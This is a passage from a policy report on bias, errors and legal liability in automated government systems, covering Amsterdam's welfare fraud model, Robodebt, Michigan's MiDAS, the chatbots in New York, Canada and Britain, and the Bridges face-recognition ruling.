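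- In *Land Oberösterreich* (2021), an Austrian region required non-EU citizens with long-term residence to prove basic German before they could receive housing assistance. The court held that the directive did not cover a rule that applied to all non-EU citizens alike.

These rulings affect what an agency should measure. A gap in answer quality for "non-native speakers" in general may be too broad to support a claim under the directive. Worse answers to questions in Romani, or in Dutch as Turkish speakers tend to write it, would more closely resemble the Bulgarian meter case.

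The privacy regulator faced the same obstacle in the childcare case. It found the link between nationality and ethnic origin too weak to call the tax authority's conduct racial discrimination. It could still find discrimination by nationality, because data protection law requires fair processing and the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties ban discrimination more broadly. The regulator asked whether the two groups were comparable, whether the tax authority had distinguished between them, whether the distinction had disadvantaged one of them, and whether it had a reasonable and objective justification.

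The tax authority had to prove the justification and failed, because a more accurate indicator was available. It could have asked whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or another foreigner with a valid residence permit. Similar reasoning could apply to an AI assistant. If adding a list of everyday synonyms to the assistant's search would narrow a quality gap, an agency would find it hard to justify leaving the list out.

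### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the national risk model became public. At the time, a caseworker screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the software to take over the screening, flag fewer people, be right more often and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model's code and results, which the city released on request.

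The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged those above 0.56. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The first version was biased all the same, although how badly depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
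|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

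If one group's applications need investigation more often, only a perfect model can equalise all these measures. The figures in the table imply that investigators judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to need investigation. Suppose that, in each group, a model flagged half of the applications that needed investigation, and a third of its flags were wrong. Among 100 Dutch applicants, it would wrongly flag about 12 of the 53 who did not need investigation, or 22%. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, it would wrongly flag 15 of 40, or 37.5%. The investigators' judgements may also have been biased, in which case the true difference between the groups is unknown.

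In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do before replacing them. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

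The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and so did the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong.

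A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women. The MIT experiment on biographies later found a similar combined effect in language models.

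In 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation.

The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The improvement is hard to check because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could no longer be compared on the same applications. The city's doubt about the bias result seems reasonable. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% difference would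 mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. Screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's test had found to be biased.

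### The limits of testing before launch

Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. This accurately described the test, but the result did not hold in live use.

Amsterdam's system flagged too many people partly because of its training data. More than half the cases in that data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A threshold set on such data will be too low for ordinary use, and the city could have corrected this by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or the numbers may have been too small to show a real pattern.

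Tests before launch are still worth doing. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city dropped the model after journalists exposed its bias. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that officials could have found the problem earlier by examining the categories built into the model. Failing a test before launch can be a good reason to reject a system, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the system will treat people equally in use.

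An acceptance test for an assistant has the same weakness, because the buyer chooses the questions rather than the public. After launch, the agency would also need to grade a sample of real answers for each group, with enough cases to distinguish a gap between groups from chance. Keeping the old service running for a randomly chosen share of users would provide the comparison that Amsterdam lost. The agency should decide beforehand how large a gap would make it stop, since Amsterdam had to decide this after seeing its results.

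## Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment fraud system: who paid

Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. Australia and Michigan used automated systems to accuse people on a far larger scale, and settling who should pay took years of litigation. Neither system used a language model, and many of the false accusations came from simple arithmetic. Claimants in Michigan also sued the companies behind the software, so their case gives some idea of what the user of a faulty assistant might recover from its supplier.

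### How averaging created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, describes this method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

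Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no income. Her tax records show A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose also, to simplify the rules, that she can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Averaging would then show an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing.

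Averaging understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but she was not on benefits then, so this error does not reduce her debt. The same check would not have created a false debt for someone with steady pay. The false debts fell on people whose earnings rose and fell, such as casual and seasonal workers.

The department asked people to explain the discrepancy and raised a debt against those who did not provide enough information. It collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

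### The legal collapse

Australian law required the government to calculate benefits from what people earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a paper noting that new legislation might be needed. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards left out averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, later found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

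The tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department kept using the method. Claimants filed a class action in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024).

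In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and recommended in a sealed chapter that the authorities consider action against several people (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). The commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had been apparent by early 2017, almost three years before the government stopped it.

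### What Australia paid

The only new money in the first robodebt settlement was A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. Shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid unlawful debts, it would come to about A$294 each. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) describes the settlement as a payout of more than A$1.8 billion, which is roughly the sum of the new money and the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts. People had never paid or owed about A$1 billion of those debts, and another A$751 million was a refund of what they had paid.

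The Royal Commission made a second settlement possible. In the original class action, claimants had argued that the government was negligent and had unjustly enriched itself. The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, that supported a claim for *misfeasance in public office*. To win such a claim, a person must prove that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and caused harm that they intended, foresaw or recklessly ignored.

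Two claimants sought permission in September 2024 to appeal against the first settlement, and a year later the government agreed to a new one. Beach approved it in June 2026. He thought the case for misfeasance was even stronger from 2017 onwards, but no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim because the parties settled.

The Australian government will pay up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs. A company that funded the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation. Most people who lost money to a false debt can take A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, must show some other loss to receive A$1,000. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Partners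 and relatives of people who died partly because of a debt can also claim if the death made them ill.

People who answered the department's letter and then received a debt based on their real income get nothing from the settlement. Everyone else had to register for compensation, and about 125,000 people had done so by June 2026, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That number equals 29% of the number of people who received unlawful debts, and some registrants will prove ineligible. One objector argued that many victims were too vulnerable or marginalised to understand that they needed to register. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

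The New Daily puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. Excluding debts that nobody had paid, the cash total is about A$1.4 billion, all of it from taxpayers and more than half of it refunds. The claimants accused five senior officials of misfeasance but sued only the Commonwealth, which they said was responsible for its employees' actions.

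### Michigan's automated accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. The system cost US$47 million, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Until August 2015, it issued many fraud findings without human involvement.

MiDAS used much the same shortcut as Robodebt, spreading a quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks, according to a complaint by claimants that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. A worker who earned US$6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned US$500 in each week she was on benefits.

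The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which people often stopped checking once their benefits ended. The questionnaire did not explain why the claimant was suspected, but one question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Certain answers, or no answer within ten days, led to a finding of deliberate fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received US$4,000 would owe US$20,000 before interest. In both Michigan and Australia, failing to reply could be enough to create a debt, which would have been particularly hard on people who struggled to read official English.

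In December 2016 the agency announced that it had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93% of them. The review covered less than half of the 53,633 flagged cases counted in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), though the 93% is often quoted as the system's error rate. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a fuller review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

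Investigators seem to have helped, although their cases may have differed from the rest, and a 44% reversal rate is still very high. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The software could find mismatches in the records, but the records did not show intent. The agency began refunding more than US$20.8 million.

### Bauserman: suing the state

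In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman, a former recipient, that he owed US$19,910 for fraud. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. Three months later it accepted that he had been eligible and had misled nobody, and it later returned his money. He and two others sued for damages in 2015. Another group brought a federal case, which ended in 2017 with an agreement on reforms (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). The agreement included no damages for past harm.

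The agency first argued that Bauserman and the others had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they had six months from the day the agency first deprived them of property. Bauserman had met that deadline, but one of his fellow claimants had not.

The agency also argued that the claimants could not seek damages from the state for a violation of its constitution. The claimants relied on *due process*, the right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes someone's property. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The majority held that courts can award damages for a constitutional violation unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. It found the ordinary appeal against a benefit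 decision inadequate because the claimants were challenging how the agency had taken their property. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

Three months later the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,000 people were to share the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages about US$6,700 each before any legal fees. A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Michigan that everyone in the class would receive more than they had lost.

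But the class left out many of the people the agency had accused. The agency first estimated that the automated findings had affected at least 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Some never lost money. Others were ineligible because of when the state first took their money, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022).

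### Cahoo: suing the officials and the suppliers

Patti Jo Cahoo, who said a false fraud finding led to her eviction, filed a federal lawsuit with four others in March 2017. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so the group sued officials and three contractors instead. FAST Enterprises configured MiDAS, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions managed the project.

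The negligence, product liability and warranty claims against the companies failed in 2018. Judge David Lawson accepted that a faulty fraud system could be expected to harm people who claimed benefits. But he held that Michigan's negligence and product liability law did not cover their financial losses, and he did not allow damages for distress without physical injury. The warranty claims failed because the claimants had not bought or used the software and the companies had made them no promises. People who lose benefits after a wrong answer from an AI assistant could face the same rule on financial loss, although unlike the Michigan claimants, they would have used the product.

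The due process claim lasted longer. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while exercising state power. A state contract alone does not bring a company under the statute, but Lawson found that these companies might have worked closely enough with the agency to qualify. Other constitutional claims over unequal treatment and the seizure of property also survived at first, but the parties later agreed to drop them.

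In March 2021 Lawson ruled that the due process claim against CSG and FAST could go to trial. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), he relied heavily on the procurement documents. The state had used CSG's expertise to write its request for proposals, which called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG had recommended averaging earnings when better information was missing. It had also given some good advice, including a clearer questionnaire, which the agency ignored. FAST had developed the templates for the agency's letters and agreed to make them comply with state and federal law.

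Both companies blamed the agency, which had the final say. Lawson answered that a supplier can be liable if the agency's actions were a foreseeable result of the supplier's work. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson rejected this defence because the law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and the state to tell people clearly what they were accused of. His ruling did not make either company liable, but it meant that following a customer's specification was not in itself a defence.

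Lawson had refused to let the claimants represent a wider class and had dismissed one of the original five. In June 2023 a federal appeals court granted the last two officials *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to the opinion, in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency had sent the remaining four claimants notices and offered them appeals months or years before they lost any money. Earlier cases had concerned people whose current benefits stopped without a hearing.

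Private companies cannot claim that immunity. CSG and FAST settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The four claimants received US$180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*), about 0.4% of the reported price of MiDAS. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial, and FAST's added that the claimants had conceded the company was not responsible for any harm.

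It is hard to base a claim about an information assistant on due process. In the hypothetical case of Elena, who received the wrong deadline in Spanish, she lost her benefits through a later decision, not through the assistant's answer. If the agency gave her proper notice and a chance to appeal, it may have met its constitutional duty even though its assistant had misled her.

### Tennessee: correcting the system without damages

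Due process claims can also force an agency to change its procedures. In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, families in Tennessee challenged the loss of their Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's Medicaid agency, TennCare, had introduced an eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, due process and disability discrimination law. The families had sued the agency's director, not Deloitte, seeking coverage and lawful procedures rather than damages. Such a case can help everyone in the programme and avoids the state's immunity, but it does not make the supplier pay or compensate people for their losses while uninsured.

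### Who paid, and how long it took

| | Robodebt | Bauserman | Cahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the government | A$751 million in refunds and up to A$660.5 million in two settlements | US$20 million, besides the agency's own refunds | No damages from the last two officials, who won immunity |
| Paid by software suppliers | Nothing; the claimants sued only the government | Nothing; the claimants sued only the agency | US$180,000 |
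| People compensated | Up to 381,000 in the first settlement; about 125,000 registered for the second | About 3,000 | 4 |
| Time from lawsuit to redress | November 2019 to 2022 for the first settlement, and to July 2028 (expected) for the last payments | 2015 to early 2024 | March 2017 to January 2024 |

The table doesn't include all the harm to claimants. Many Australians waited years to get back money they should never have paid. The New Daily reports that some went without food and some took their own lives. In Michigan, Bauserman got his refund within months, but compensation for people in his position took more than eight years.

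Bridge Michigan reported that the state also planned to spend US$78 million on replacing MiDAS, almost four times what it paid the Bauserman class. A state that wants its suppliers to share such costs has to rely mainly on its contracts with them. Michigan would have had a weak case on a central issue, the decisions made without staff, because its own request for proposals had asked for them.

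## Government chatbots in New York, Canada and Britain

Robodebt and MiDAS produced letters and debts that people could contest, but a wrong answer from an information assistant often leaves no trace, because the person closes the window and acts on the answer. The public therefore learns about such errors mainly when somebody tests the assistant. Journalists tested the one in New York and auditors tested the one in Canada, while most of the British evidence comes from the team that built the tool.

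### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for small businesses in autumn 2023, as part of a plan to bring city services together on a site called MyCity. Mayor Eric Adams promised owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the integrator Nuvalence worked on it with the city's small business department. The groundwork alone cost about US$600,000, according to *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (Shibu, 2024). In *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, Brennan (2024) told the city council that the city's agreement with Microsoft was not public, and that Microsoft had called the training data "proprietary to the vendor" when the city asked about it. She spoke on behalf of the AI Now Institute, a group critical of large technology companies.

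In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions a business owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, reports that the chatbot wrongly answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash, employers could take workers' tips, and no rules covered notice of changes to staff schedules. The chatbot also told a housing lawyer who ran her own test that landlords could lock tenants out and charge whatever rent they liked.

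The people most at risk from these answers were tenants and workers, who had probably never used the chatbot. Comparing answers between groups of users would miss this kind of harm.

The Markup also found similar errors in languages other than English, but it did not measure whether the chatbot did worse in any language. Answers to the same question also varied. The chatbot correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers but gave ten colleagues the wrong answer, so a single test could have missed the error.

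Adams kept the chatbot online, conceding that it was "wrong in some areas". When Shibu tried it that week, the city had corrected some answers, but the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16. It also missed a rule on credit card surcharges that had taken effect in February. An out-of-date source page could explain the surcharge mistake, but would less easily explain why the chatbot still said shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020.

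### How New York measured accuracy

In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot from business rules to general city services. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, published an *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity. The report contains some of the few tests of how a live government assistant responds to imperfect English.

The auditors asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. When they moved "kid" to the end of the question, they got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The auditors concluded that these problems might disproportionately affect people with learning disabilities or people who speak English as a second language.

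That worry is reasonable, and Minh, who asked about his benefits in halting English, is the kind of user the auditors had in mind, but their examples don't establish it. They also asked the same question about restaurant rubbish twice, and the chatbot refused to answer the first time and answered fully the second, so chance could explain the difference between two wordings. The auditors would have needed to ask each version many times and compare the results. They also tested the chatbot in languages other than English, but the report doesn't give the results.

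The city's technology office disputed the findings and claimed that accuracy exceeded 95% every week. The New York City Comptroller found that the office had calculated accuracy using the number of prompts it had recorded as the denominator, not the number of questions people had asked. Using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office's figure also left out answers that its own staff had marked as having "room for improvement". In one weekly report, the office reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 about government services, including five on childcare.

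The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. The auditors calculated that 71% of it was negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of responses. Both figures seem to come from roughly the same 50 negative ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked slightly more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively, which is 71% of the ratings and about 2.3% of the questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because people who rate answers are unlikely to be typical users, and someone who has been misled may still be satisfied.

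To show that it had tested the chatbot, the office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors did not say whether the test came before the launch. The summary was too brief for them to tell whether the test covered inaccurate or inconsistent answers. In the reply that the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, the office wrote that staff reviewed answers weekly, including for bias and discrimination, but it gave no results for any group of users.

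The city had chosen not to collect information about who was asking, as its technology chief explained at a council hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). This was good for privacy, but it also meant the city could not contact people who had received a wrong answer. The city could still have compared groups by the language and fluency of their questions.

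Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and cited it as a possible saving when he explained a US$12 billion budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the site's reporting and suggested the cut. The city took the chatbot down by 4 February, 22 months after the first article.

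### Canada's Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects taxes and pays some benefits, has a chatbot called Charlie on its website. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), it has cost more than C$18 million and handled over 18 million questions, or roughly C$1 per question.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) is mainly about the CRA's telephone service, but the auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI chatbots answered five.

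Six questions are too few to estimate Charlie's overall accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample, two correct answers would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 78%. Charlie had at one point met a 70% threshold in the CRA's own testing. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would answer two or fewer of six questions correctly about one time in fourteen.

The auditors tested the human agents more thoroughly. They made 167 calls between February and May 2025 to ask general questions, then checked a sample of recorded calls from real taxpayers. The table shows how often agents answered general questions accurately and completely.

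| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded calls: accurate | Recorded calls: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 80% |

The test of Charlie had only six questions, too few to show whether it did better than the agents. Charlie scored 33%, compared with the agents' 17% on individual taxes, but its questions were spread evenly over three subjects. On the same mix, the agents would score about 42%.

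The agents did much better on the recorded calls, perhaps because real callers asked easier questions. An agency or seller could similarly raise an assistant's score a lot by testing it on easier questions.

Callers' satisfaction didn't show whether the answers were accurate either. The CRA reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, based on surveys covering less than 2% of answered calls. The auditors also found that when the CRA's reviewers noticed an agent had misinformed a caller, nobody corrected the information. The auditors' recommendation on accuracy covers only the human agents, and they don't discuss what warning Charlie gave its users.

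The Charlie they tested was also a different kind of product from the assistants agencies are buying now. It was a rule-based system and did not generate new text, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports. The CRA replaced it with a generative version in November 2025. The month before, it had told a parliamentary committee that its generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

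The CRA says the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before release. According to iPhone in Canada, the agency says it cannot confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. This is a poor reason for not having a figure, because if the true rate is near 90%, marking a random sample of 400 answers would measure it to within about three percentage points.

A larger sample could also be used to compare results in English and French. The CRA's contact centres work in both languages, but the audit broke down its results only by subject. Four of the five models in the medical experiment described earlier reasoned better in English than in French, so the CRA has good reason to report results for each language separately.

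### Britain's GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) introduced GOV.UK Chat in stages, starting with a trial by hundreds of invited users in late 2023. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), but the answers were not accurate enough for an official website. GDS changed the system and ran two larger pilots rather than launching the tool on the strength of those ratings.

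The first of these pilots was on the GOV.UK website, starting with people who used the site to run a business, and the second was in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (December 2025) that it would open the tool to the public, beginning with the app. Accuracy and user satisfaction both improved in the pilots, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The tool officially launched in May 2026, about two and a half years after the first trial. In August GDS was still calling it experimental.

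GDS did far more testing before launch than New York can document. It also marked partly complete answers as failures, so its 90% accuracy reflects a stricter standard than New York's 95%. But GDS was marking its own product, and the 90% figure combines all users. LITRG, the low-income tax group, provided a useful outside check in May, with mixed results, but it covered only tax.

The pilots also did not show how well the tool serves people who did not take part. Business owners ask more about VAT than about housing benefit, and app users have a smartphone and are willing to use it for government business. People who struggle with both English and technology may have been scarce at every stage. The pilots collected 26,000 questions, so GDS may well have enough from people with weak English to score those separately. If not, it could recruit more such people.

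### Disclaimers

On its original page, New York described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After The Markup's investigation, the city described the chatbot more prominently as a beta product, meaning an unfinished version on public trial, and told people to double-check answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot contradicted this by answering yes when asked whether it could be used for professional business advice. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking it anything.

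None of these warnings made the answers more accurate. A general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so a careful user has to check them all and might as well start with the official page. Brennan made a similar objection, asking who gains any efficiency from a chatbot whose answers people must fact-check.

Links make a chatbot's answers easier to check. GOV.UK Chat shows them with its answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). New York told people to check the links from its chatbot, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave none.

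Even with good links, a disclaimer helps some people much more than others. Ruth, the fluent English speaker in the earlier example, can check the source page, but Elena, who asked in Spanish, gets a link to a page in English. If both get the same wrong answer with the same warning, Ruth is more likely to catch the mistake. A disclaimer can therefore widen the difference in outcomes even when both people get equally good answers. Whether it protects the agency from a claim for compensation is a separate legal question.

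A more specific warning would probably help more. Whenever someone asks when to report a change, an assistant could show the deadline from the official page, word for word and in the user's language. The agency could also block topics that the assistant handles badly and direct people to staff instead. New York seems to have limited which questions its chatbot would answer, but the chatbot later also refused to answer questions about rubbish collection and cash assistance, which it was supposed to cover.

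### Staged release

A staged release limits how many people receive bad answers while the agency is still finding faults. GDS found its accuracy problem in a trial with hundreds of invited users, whereas New York learned of many of its problems from The Markup's investigation, five months after opening the chatbot to everyone.

It also makes delay easier to accept, because nobody yet depends on the service. In New York, the commercial and political pressure was against delay. At a panel in March 2024, Nuvalence's co-founder praised the small business commissioner's team for always asking "How do we get to yes?" He said they worked through concerns and did not use them to slow things down.

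Labeling an assistant "beta" does not by itself provide this protection. New York's chatbot kept that label for more than two years while anyone could use it, and officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta. A stage works as a safeguard only if it limits who can use the assistant and sets a result that the assistant must achieve before the next group gets access. If the agency wants equal quality, that result must include a separate score for people like Minh and Elena, and the trial must include enough of them to produce one.

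## The British equality duty, the Bridges ruling and Home Office tools

New York City never published results showing how well its chatbot worked for any group of users. A British public body that failed to check how well its assistant served different groups could be breaking the law, even if nobody showed that the assistant was biased.

### What the duty requires

The public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires a public authority, when exercising its functions, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Race includes nationality, which the EU's Race Equality Directive leaves out. Language is not listed, but it can be a proxy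 for race, as it can in EU law.

The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides. After proper consideration, an authority may adopt a policy that suits some groups less well, provided the policy is not itself unlawful discrimination. People enforce the duty through judicial review, in which a court can declare a decision unlawful or overturn it. A breach of section 149 gives nobody a right to compensation, so Elena would need a separate claim to recover her lost benefits.

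The equality duty applies only partly to immigration. An authority carrying out immigration functions need not consider how to advance equality of opportunity by age, religion, nationality or ethnic origin. It must still consider how to eliminate unlawful discrimination, although the Act lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment based on nationality.

### The Bridges case

The leading authority on purchased software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police had a licence for NeoFace Watch, a face recognition program developed by NEC. The force mounted cameras on vans and poles at public events. The software measured each passing face and compared it with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity between two faces passed a set threshold, an officer looked at both images and decided whether to act.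 The force used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had captured him twice. He argued, among other things, that the force had never found out whether the software, NeoFace Watch, made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. A lower court said this argument had "an air of unreality" because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal answered that this put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make authorities look for information they might otherwise overlook.

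The force relied partly on having an officer check each match. The court held that these checks did not satisfy the duty, because people also misidentify faces and the checks gave the force no information about bias in the software.

The force also relied on figures from one of its constables, who had reviewed 290 alerts and concluded that he had seen no bias. The software was wrong in 124 of 188 alerts for men (66%) and 84 of 102 for women (82%). Many of the false alerts for women involved the same two people on the watchlist, who looked like a lot of other people. Almost all the alerts, true and false, concerned white people.

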